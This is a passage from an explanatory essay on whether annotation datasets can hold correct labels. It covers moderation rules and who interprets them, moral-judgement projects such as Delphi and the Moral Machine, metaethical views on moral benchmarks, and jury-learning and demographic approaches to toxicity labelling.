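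But when two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, disagreed about a post, the researchers often couldn't agree on which decision was better, and their score was only 0.27. For example, Gemma labelled a crude insult that mentioned Christ "intolerance", while Qwen labelled it "rude". One researcher accepted both labels, and the other preferred Gemma's. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second task used only disputed posts and also allowed the answers "both" and "neither". Still, the same policy made the label clear for most posts and left more than one reasonable label for others.

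Broad principles leave more room for interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five other language models whether chatbot responses complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in over 85%. A longer document doesn't necessarily prevent such disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models judge compliance using the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the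 time, though the researchers had designed the test questions to bring values into conflict.

He and colleagues then told their five models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of models that give answer *y*. A three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97, and a unanimous answer has 0. The instructions generally reduced entropy, though for some rules only a few of the 12 strategies did. But if a narrow reading led all five models to answer "complies" and a broad one led all five to answer "violates", entropy would be zero both times, and someone would still have to choose between the readings.

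### Who writes the rule and who interprets it

Annotators who follow a written rule no longer report their own views, but their labels still reflect the view of whoever wrote the rule. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement in the hate-speech experiment, but 20 annotators who apply them faithfully all reproduce the same person's view of hate speech. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses which belief to write down can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. They also point out that people can read and challenge written guidelines, which is an advantage over unstated standards.

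That is possible only if the guidelines are public. Bluesky publishes its general policy but not the detailed rules that its human moderators follow. Majumdar and colleagues therefore had to supplement the policy with rules from Hive, a company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

A platform that writes a rule has the authority to decide what violates it. If it defines hate speech narrowly, "no violation" can be the correct label for a vicious post, though the post may still be harmful and the definition unfair. The rule also doesn't settle who should judge offence where there is no rule, or whether a moral verdict can be correct. The platform's authority may also be open to challenge. He and colleagues note that elections, courts and public records hold lawmakers to account, while the people who write principles for AI systems face no comparable checks.

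Hart quoted the English bishop Benjamin Hoadly, who held that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is its true lawgiver. Hart thought this went too far, and compared a court to the official scorer in a game of cricket. The scorer's decision is final, so a recorded run counts even if the batsman never moved. But the decision is still wrong, because the scoring rule hasn't changed. The scorer would be unable to make a mistake only in a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

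Many datasets treat a designated authority's decision as the correct label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to label content from a written policy and checks it against labels from the policy specialists, which serve as the ground truth. Alipour and colleagues treat the last moderator's action as the ground truth because it is the decision that stood. They found that moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience, and they interpret this as experts correcting less experienced peers. It may also show that senior moderators are more willing to overrule others. Under either explanation, the last action is still incorrect if it misreads the forum's rule.

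People can also disagree about who decides how a rule applies. Majumdar and colleagues examined posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled even though they resembled ones it had labelled, and found violations in 35% of them. They also judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled to be safe. They describe the first result as a gap in Bluesky's coverage. Bluesky probably overlooked some of those posts, but its moderators may have read the policy differently in other cases. The policy's wording can show that one side is wrong about a clear threat, but when a post is arguably just rude, neither label is a mistake until Bluesky decides which reading to enforce.

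The writer of a rule therefore largely decides the clear cases and leaves the rest mostly to whoever interprets it. A project can at least make the interpreter's choices visible by having annotators record which guideline each label rests on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. This would help to distinguish annotators who applied different guidelines from those who understood the same one differently. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and attention to a community's wider values, which a model given the rules doesn't provide.

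This matters more as one model interprets rules for many communities. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model that labels content according to whatever policy the user supplies, so a forum can write its own rules without training its own classifier. But all the forums that use the model then rely on the same interpretation of unclear words. The five models that He and colleagues tested tended to interpret rules broadly unless told otherwise. A forum that wants a narrow interpretation would need to ask for one, then label some borderline comments itself to check that the model complies.

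## Moral verdicts: whether a dataset can hold correct answers in ethics

A forum can decide what violates its own rules, but it can't make cruelty acceptable by writing a rule that permits it. People who call an action wrong usually mean more than that it breaks somebody's rule, so writing the guidelines doesn't seem to be enough to make a moral label correct. Two projects have nevertheless collected moral judgements on a huge scale, one to train a language model and the other to learn how people think self-driving cars should behave in a crash.

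### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday situations. Its creators at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021. They had trained it on 1.7 million examples, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

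About 1.5 million of those examples came from a dataset introduced in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) and became training data in several steps.

1. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories.
2. Crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. One rule was "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."
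3. Other annotations separated the action in each rule from the judgement and recorded how good or bad the action was.
4. The Delphi team used templates to turn the rules into questions and answers. They also reversed many rules automatically, so that "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" produced a second example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with an answer that disagreed.

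The 1.7 million examples therefore contain far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements. Delphi also gave its users one short answer, although the rules contained more than one verdict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules included that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge.

To test Delphi, the team showed crowdworkers 1,000 of its answers to new examples. Three people judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that Delphi was right 92.8% of the time by this measure. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. These figures measure how often crowdworkers accepted the answers, which is what the team set out to predict.

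Some of Delphi's failures were plain errors of prediction. It labelled committing genocide "okay" "if it creates jobs", which few of the annotators can have believed. It labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. Metz (2021) reports in *Can a machine learn morality?* that a psychologist asked Delphi about killing one person to save others. Delphi labelled this acceptable to save 100 people, but not to save 101.

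Some of Delphi's answers reflected the people who supplied the labels, who were mostly educated, white and American. Its answer for eating with the left hand in India was "it's normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every output that disagreed with a statement as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and 6.1% for statements about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%, perhaps because the first wording can be read as describing how the world is.

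This test needed a moral standard that didn't come from Delphi's annotators. Jiang and colleagues assumed that everyone should have every right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they acknowledge that this overrules anyone who supports slavery. That is surely reasonable, but it means they didn't let crowd opinion decide every moral question.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to ask people to choose between crash outcomes. In one case, a driverless car could stay on course and kill three elderly people, or hit a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy in the car. Other cases varied the victims' number, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

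The website collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* puts the number of participants at 2.3 million. Of these, 491,921 gave details such as their age, income and politics, and MIT News reports that moral preferences didn't differ markedly along those lines. They differed more by region. The researchers found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 responses, which PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* describes as follows:

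- western, covering Europe and North America
- eastern, covering East Asian and Middle Eastern countries with Confucian or Islamic backgrounds
- southern, covering Central and South America.

The preference for saving younger people over older ones, for example, was strongest in the southern cluster and weakest in the eastern one. A worldwide average hides such differences. It also includes only people who chose to visit the website, who are a poor sample of their countries.

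Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using these choices to make decisions. Their system learns a model of each participant's preferences and combines the models into a summary. When a new dilemma arises, it predicts how people would rank the options and applies a voting rule to choose one. They built a version with data from 1.3 million participants.

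*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) quotes the voting proposal's aim of automating decisions "even in the absence of such ground-truth principles", so the proposal doesn't assume that a vote discovers the moral truth. A town can likewise vote on where to build a library without thinking that there is one correct site. But the result is then correct only in the sense that the procedure selected it, and someone has to defend the procedure, including the weight it gives each voter.

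### "Most people judge it wrong" and "it is wrong"

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that systems like Delphi turn averaged opinion into a verdict. They compare this to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging can work for an ox, they argue, because someone can check its weight, but morality has no single answer that anyone can verify. They point out that in parts of Europe a majority holds hostile views about Roma people. A model trained on that majority's judgements could present the prejudice as a moral finding.

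They also deny that Delphi merely describes what people think, because telling someone that an action is wrong is a way of telling them not to do it. In their view, societies work out their ethics through debate, and a model that issues verdicts gives people nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

Jiang and colleagues replied to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of this critique. They distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", and say that Delphi's answers support only claims of the first kind. They point out that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them.

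| | "Most people judge X wrong" | "X is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | People's opinions | The action |
| How to investigate it | Ask a representative sample | Examine the facts and the reasons for and against |
| Does a change in majority opinion change the answer? | Yes | On most views, not by itself |

Saying that most people accept a practice is different from saying that the practice is right. Someone who says that most people accept eating meat, but that eating meat is wrong, may be mistaken but isn't contradicting themselves.

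The distinction defends the research well, but the website less so. A survey reports what share of a named population gave each answer. When a user asked Delphi about having an abortion, the website printed "Delphi says: you should." Metz reports that after complaints, the team replaced "says" with "speculates" and added a warning not to use the answers as advice. But "speculates" still sounds like a guess about what is right, not about what a group of American crowdworkers would say. An answer such as "about 70% of our annotators would probably call this acceptable" would have been descriptive and shown users that 30% might disagree.

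Talat and colleagues go too far in claiming that providing moral judgements is normative regardless of context. A historian can predict how a Victorian judge would have viewed divorce without advising anyone against divorce. A model could do something similar if its users understood whose opinions it was predicting.

### Whether a moral benchmark needs moral facts

Beyond predicting opinion, developers often want to know whether a model's decisions are ethical. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark, meaning a dataset with a method of scoring, can measure this. Its main argument has the following steps.

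1. A benchmark compares a model's answers with a ground truth.
2. A ground truth in ethics requires moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks.
3. The people who build the benchmark must be able to know those facts.
4. It is highly contentious whether there are any such facts for people to know.
5. Researchers who build moral benchmarks are therefore taking a disputed claim for granted.

This shows that moral benchmarks rest on a disputed assumption, but not that they are impossible. On this argument, they would be impossible only if moral facts didn't exist or nobody could know them, and LaCroix and Luccioni don't try to settle whether moral facts exist. They add that even if such facts exist, no dataset can cover the endless variety of rare situations. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a system will always behave well. But a benchmark can still identify some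 systems that behave badly, just as a driving test identifies some bad drivers without covering every road.

The second step is also open to challenge because it assumes that moral claims can be correct only if realism is true. Philosophers have proposed several other accounts of what a moral claim is.

| View | What would make "X is wrong" correct | What a majority label provides |
|---|---|---|
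| Realism | A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Evidence, if the annotators are reliable |
| Relativism | The standards of a particular culture or person | The answer for a group, but only if its standards are whatever most members accept |
| Constructivism | Principles that people would reach by a suitable process of reasoning | Material for the reasoning to start from |
| Expressivism | On early versions nothing, because the claim expresses an attitude | A count of attitudes |
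| Error theory | Objective values, which do not exist | A false claim |

Moral realism doesn't make majority labels correct, even though it seems to be the view most favourable to a benchmark. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a realist could compare moral judgements to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, whose average is often close to the truth. This works only if people's errors tend to cancel out. If each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it even less likely to be right. Counting the marbles shows whether the average guess is close, but there is no equally simple way to check a majority's moral judgement.

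Under relativism, a label can be correct without any universal moral facts, provided that it names the standard it applies. A dataset could therefore use the label "wrong by the standards of this community". But if those standards are the majority's views, a reformer who opposes a popular injustice is mistaken until enough people change their minds. Relativists can avoid this by saying that a community's standards include principles its members fail to live up to, but then counting their opinions is not enough to determine the label.

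A constructivist could instead treat the crowd's judgements as raw material for working out moral principles. Jiang and colleagues take no side between this kind of view and realism, and build on a method of the philosopher John Rawls that they consider compatible with both. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the principles behind them. He later argued that people should also use principles of justice to correct their judgements, revising each in light of the other, a method now called reflective equilibrium. This helps to answer Talat and colleagues' complaint that conflicting judgements can't produce a coherent ethics, since people can start with conflicting judgements and revise them.

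In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls called for the considered judgements of competent people, who know about the world, keep an open mind and can imagine other people's interests, rather than a poll of everyone. A crowdworker may have all these qualities, but a ten-word description gives them little information to consider.

The journal version of the Delphi work tests a simple way to correct moral judgments learned from a crowd. It combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that best fits them all. This improved results on morally charged trick questions by 3.7% but reduced them on ordinary examples by 2.0%. The rules can overrule a bad prediction, but they also depend on someone's judgment about which rules to include.

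Expressivists differ over whether a moral label can be correct. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that calling theft wrong expresses disapproval and states nothing true or false. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, allow that moral claims can be called true, roughly as a way of endorsing them. On that view, developers could call their benchmark's answers correct, but they would be taking a moral stand rather than reporting a discovery.

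### Benchmarks of easy cases

One response is to test models only on judgements that nearly everyone shares. ETHICS, one of the datasets in Delphi's training data, consists of scenarios that its makers considered clear-cut. A developer can reject a model that approves of genocide without choosing a theory from the table, just as a teacher can mark "7 + 5 = 13" wrong without knowing whether numbers exist. Realists, constructivists and most relativists would say that the model's approval is mistaken. Ayer would share the developer's disapproval, and even an error theorist would have practical reasons not to release the model.

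This seems right to the extent that people can be more confident that genocide is wrong than they are of any theory about what wrongness is. But the strength of the reasons against genocide justifies this confidence, not the number of people who agree. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next. A benchmark that included only judgements shared by nearly everyone surveyed might have labelled slavery acceptable if the survey had included only slaveholders.

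Results on easy cases are also weak evidence about hard ones. Two models could both get full marks and then give opposite advice about euthanasia. The dilemmas in the Moral Machine are at the other extreme. Its crash scenarios resemble trolley problems, which philosophers invented to bring moral principles into conflict. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. A moral realist could reply that a hard question may still have an answer, but showing that a car makes the popular choice would not show that the choice is right.

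### Disagreement without a mistake

Suppose two siblings disagree about whether it would be wrong to move their father into a care home. They know the same facts, and both have thought about it carefully. An observer might not want to say that either has made a mistake. Max Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a case like this by two conditions:

- one person believes a claim and the other believes its negation
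- neither has made a mistake.

When two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, it seems at first that one of them must be mistaken, since the claim is either true or false. One way out is to say that "wrong" is short for "wrong by my standards". Both people could then be right, but they would no longer contradict each other, just as there is no contradiction when one person says "I'm hungry" and another says "I'm not hungry". Kölbel instead proposes that they disagree about the same claim, which can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. Each avoids a mistake by believing what is true from their own perspective.

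In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), John MacFarlane developed a related form of relativism, in which the truth of some claims depends on the standards of whoever is assessing them, not just on those of the speaker. An adult who no longer likes a childhood dessert can therefore say that their younger self was wrong to call it delicious, because the claim is false by the adult's current standards, even though it was true by the child's.

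The obvious objection is that this leaves the siblings nothing to disagree about. If each accepts that the other's view is true from the other's perspective, they seem only to have found that they differ, as people do when one likes coriander and the other doesn't. MacFarlane can reply that their beliefs can't both be accurate by any single standard, so neither sibling can simply add the other's belief to their own. They also have one father and must make one decision. The point about accuracy explains why their beliefs conflict, but it is less clear that it explains why they should keep arguing, unless they hope to change each other's standards or suspect that one of them has missed something.

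In ethics, calling a label "faultless" can wrongly suggest that it deserves as much respect as any other. A slaveholder might apply the standards of a slaveholding society perfectly, but on MacFarlane's account, people who reject those standards can still say that the slaveholder's view is false. The slaveholder is faultless only in having followed their own standards.

If some moral disagreements are faultless, a dataset could still record them, but it would need to link each label to the person whose standards it reflects. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tried something like this with a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Using 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people, they trained models to predict a particular person's verdict, based partly on that person's other comments.

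The best model predicted 86.1% of verdicts correctly when the training data could include other verdicts on the same conflict. It did just as well (86.0%) for people who weren't in the training data. For new conflicts, no model did better than 69.6%, although always answering "not in the wrong" would match about 71% of verdicts in the dataset as a whole. The models seem to have relied heavily on how other people had judged the same conflict. This suggests that the verdicts depended more on the conflict than on who was judging it, as they would if people largely shared a standard, whether or not that standard was a good one.

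### Hume's qualified critics

The view in David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) falls between "the majority decides" and "nobody can be wrong". Hume thought beauty depends on how people respond to things, but some people are better judges than others. Good critics have good sense, notice fine differences, have practised, have compared many works, and have freed themselves from prejudice. Where such critics agree, their verdict is the standard, and an ordinary reader's judgement can be wrong by that standard.

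Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to show that some people really can detect qualities that others miss. Two men taste some wine. Both say it is good, but one complains of a hint of leather and the other of a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

Applied to moral labels, this would mean asking people who know the facts, have listened to those affected and have thought about similar cases. Their verdict could show that the majority was mistaken, even if there are no moral facts independent of all human responses. This account would also explain why Delphi's labels are weak evidence about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues complain that the examples are short snippets without context, and even a good judge would have little chance of judging such examples well.

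Good judges are hard to identify. Practice and knowledge are fairly easy to check, but prejudice is harder, because a racist may sincerely regard an anti-racist as the prejudiced one. Choosing unprejudiced judges therefore requires some of the moral judgement they were supposed to provide. Also, there is often no further fact that would settle a moral dispute. Evidence can show that a punishment caused more suffering than its supporters believed, but not how much suffering would be too much.

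Hume also accepted that good critics would sometimes differ, and he thought it blameless for a young reader to prefer Ovid and an older one Tacitus. This suggests a test for moral labels. Developers could give annotators more information and the arguments on each side, then ask them to label the item again. If their disagreement disappeared, the earlier labels were probably poor evidence. If it persisted among careful and well-informed people, the item might be indeterminate, although they could also share a blind spot.

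### Grading the reasons instead of the verdict

Recent work often examines how a model reasons about a moral problem. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that researchers tend to confuse.

- The value problem is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that members of a population *π* would give judgement *j* on question *q*.
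- The norm problem is to take a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, and produce a judgement together with a justification that follows from *T*.

Delphi and the Moral Machine concern the value problem. A model could predict public opinion perfectly without being able to justify any of it, or reason perfectly from a theory that the public rejects. Many tests measure which values a model treats as important, such as preventing harm, but caring about harm doesn't determine what to do. A utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian would refuse to use one person merely as a means to help others.

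The norm problem can have correct answers even if there are no moral facts. "Utilitarianism requires this" can be true in the same way as "this breaks the forum's rules", whether or not utilitarianism is right. As with a written rule, someone must choose the theory, and its supporters may disagree about what it implies. Most philosophers would expect a Kantian to condemn pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but whether a Kantian may divert the trolley towards one person to save five is less clear. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that no shared dataset records what each theory implies, and want experts to build one.

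Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning against a rubric. MoReBench contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each one, listing the points a good analysis should include, and an automated judge checks which of them a model's answer covers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the benchmark because even leading models had scored surprisingly low. They asked models to write their own rubrics and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

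| Model | Share of philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have much more knowledge of what matters morally than their ordinary answers show. They may be right, but the last row is a reason for caution. The rubrics from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small, old model, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini's did. Either models acquire this kind of knowledge easily, or an automated judge finds matches too readily in a long list.

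The philosophers' rubrics had faults too. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of them broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them to meet the requirement raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Across 100 dilemmas, 5,748 considerations appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Some of those the philosophers left out may be trivial, but a model that raises a good one gets no credit for it under the original rubric.

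Grading reasons avoids part of the problem. The siblings who disagree about the care home might agree that both their father's wishes and the strain on whoever looks after him matter. Ignoring his wishes makes an analysis worse, whichever decision is right. But the claim that his wishes matter is itself a moral claim, so a rubric still contains moral ground truth, though it is usually less disputed.

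The dispute arises again when someone has to weigh the considerations. MoReBench gives each criterion an importance weight, but Kierans and colleagues object that it can reward a model for listing considerations without using them to reach a decision. Two answers could mention everything in the rubric and recommend opposite things. The rubric could give both full marks, which would be fair if both decisions are reasonable. Alternatively, it could include a criterion for the right decision, but whoever added that criterion would have to defend it.

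## Toxic comments: whether the people targeted should count for more

Suppose one in ten annotators belongs to the group a comment insults, and a platform picks five annotators at random. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five belongs to the group, and a less than 1% chance that three or more do. A gold label set by majority vote will therefore nearly always reflect what people outside the group think of the insult. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that the annotators with the most relevant experience are scarce on crowdwork platforms, so the others can outvote them.

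Detailed guidelines for hate speech can reduce disagreement, but when annotators still differ, a platform could give more say over a comment's label to the people it targets. Several arguments support this, but they don't all justify the same amount of extra say.

### Jury learning

Davani and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each annotator, so that it predicts each person's answer and then takes the vote. On seven tasks it did at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further by letting a developer choose whose predicted votes count. It uses a dataset in which 17,280 Americans rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators disagreed about the same comment 35.9% of the time.

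The method has five steps.

1. Model every annotator. The model works like a film recommender, which predicts how much a particular viewer will like a film. It combines the wording of the comment, the annotator's ratings of other comments, and the ratings of people who share the annotator's race, gender, politics and so on.
2. Choose the jury's composition. The developer fills 12 seats, for example with four Black women, four White men and four people of any background. The composition can change with the topic, so that more women judge comments on an article about women's rights.
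3. Draw the jurors. The program picks annotators at random who fit the description of each seat, and repeats this to form many juries with the same composition.
4. Predict each juror's rating of the new comment.
5. Combine the ratings. The program averages them within each jury and takes the median of those averages, which limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors. It also shows how often juries with the same composition would have reached a different verdict.

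The program can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. If group *k* has *p*ₖ seats and an average predicted rating of *s*ₖ, the jury's rating is

*v* = Σ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ / 12.

Suppose one group's predicted rating is 0.6 and another's is 1.5. A jury with eight members of the first group and four of the second gives (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9, so the comment is labelled not toxic. If two seats move from the first group to the second, making six of each, the rating rises to 1.05 and the comment is labelled toxic.

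Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on 5,000 new comments. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. A version of the jury model given only each annotator's group memberships missed by 0.81. The full model, which also used how each annotator had rated other comments, missed by 0.61, so most of the improvement came from those individual ratings. The standard classifier was especially poor at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an average error of 1.12. The full model reduced this to 0.65.

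### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to each choose a 12-person jury for an imaginary platform. They analysed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone". The original dataset's annotators were 74% White. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as large on the moderators' juries, or about three-quarters of the seats.

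For the jurors the moderators chose, the jury model had an average prediction error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The lower error shows that the jury model is better at predicting what the chosen jurors would say, but not that the jurors are right. The 13.6% is also hard to interpret, because the moderators' juries differ from the standard classifier both in whose views count and in which model makes the predictions. The jury model was more accurate even when it predicted the average of ten annotators from the original dataset, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so some verdicts might have changed even if the same people's views had counted. Running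 the jury model with the original 74% White composition would separate the two effects.

The form may also have influenced the makeup of the juries. It listed seven racial categories, so a moderator who spread the seats evenly would have given White jurors only one or two of the 12. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness. But many also gave reasons for favouring particular groups. Seven mentioned a group's experience or knowledge of the issue, six mentioned its history of marginalisation or harm, and four said the sample comments targeted it.

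### Predicting what the targeted group would say

A developer who chooses a jury may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors likely to agree with the developer. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore automated the choice. One model identifies the group or groups a comment could harm. Another predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it, using each annotator's demographics and survey answers, such as whether they had been targeted by toxic comments and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

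They used the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues. The table gives average errors, so lower figures are better.

| What the model predicted | Text only | With demographics and survey answers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 22% |
| Variance among a comment's annotators | 1.16 | 0.78 | 33% |
| Average rating by the targeted group | 0.76 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Variance within the targeted group | 1.69 | 1.22 | 28% |

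The first model is the weak point, because when it identifies the wrong group, the system relies on the wrong people's views. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, got a less encouraging result from a 5,002-annotator sample of the same dataset. They started with a model that had a separate output for each annotator, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. For women's ratings, the score was 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. None of the differences they found was statistically significant.

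The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if women rate comments as slightly more toxic on average, a particular woman may be more lenient than most men. But knowing people's groups was less likely to help in this experiment. The model already had at least 20 labels from each person across the dataset, which left less for a group to add, and the researchers didn't test race, the most useful single demographic fact in Fleisig and colleagues' experiments.

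A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), did include race. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on five datasets of subjective ratings. For new texts rated by annotators who were in the training data, describing the annotators' demographics improved predictions, and giving each annotator an ID number improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably with new annotators. Among annotators in the training data, demographics helped mainly with those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique. The model was apparently using the descriptions to recognise individuals rather than learning how demographic groups tend to rate.

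This could partly explain why Fleisig and colleagues found larger gains. They split their data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both the training and test sets, and more than 91% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to only one annotator. But adding annotators' ID numbers made their predictions slightly worse, which is evidence against this explanation, though they suspect their model was bad at using numbers that have no meaning as text.

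Later tests found that demographics can help predict new annotators' labels, but not by much. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate-speech dataset in 1,400 random ways, each time testing on new comments labelled by new annotators. Demographics helped most when annotators had largely agreed on the training comments but disagreed on the test comments. They then built a model that relies on demographics mainly when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain. The chance that it would score a randomly chosen hateful comment above a harmless one rose from 87.1% to 87.4%. On a second, smaller dataset of Reddit comments, it rose from 71.6% to 75.7%.

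Demographics may matter more when a comment concerns the annotator's own group. Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ raters tended to judge homophobic comments more toxic than other raters did. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models the annotator's group and the comment's target together, and reports better predictions on two toxicity datasets. But more elaborate modelling doesn't always help. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its model improved predictions of chatbot safety ratings but predicted toxicity ratings only about as well as existing models, including jury learning.

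Another approach preserves minority views without asking annotators about their race or religion. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators who tended to give the same labels. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, classifiers trained on the groups' labels generally did better than those trained on majority labels or on each annotator separately. But this approach can't identify which group contains the people a comment targets.

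The cheapest way to consult a group is to tell a language model to answer as one of its members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 models. They compared a model's predicted ratings on a five-point scale with a group's real ratings by calculating

similarity = 1 − (|*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|) / 4,

where *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ are the shares of each set of ratings that are *k* or lower. This detects differences that an average would hide. Four men rated one comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the similarity between them is only 0.75.

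Giving models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the profile of a Black annotator made their predicted offensiveness ratings *less* similar to those of real Black annotators, by 0.074. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the overall average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly the same as everyone else's, yet a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that members of these groups take offence easily. Versions of the models without instruction training gave ratings closer to those of every group when given its profile. All 23 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better, but within this range larger models responded to profiles no more accurately than smaller ones.

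These results are a reason to doubt that a model can stand in for the people targeted. A platform can still ask those people directly, so the results don't justify giving them less say.

### What the people targeted may know

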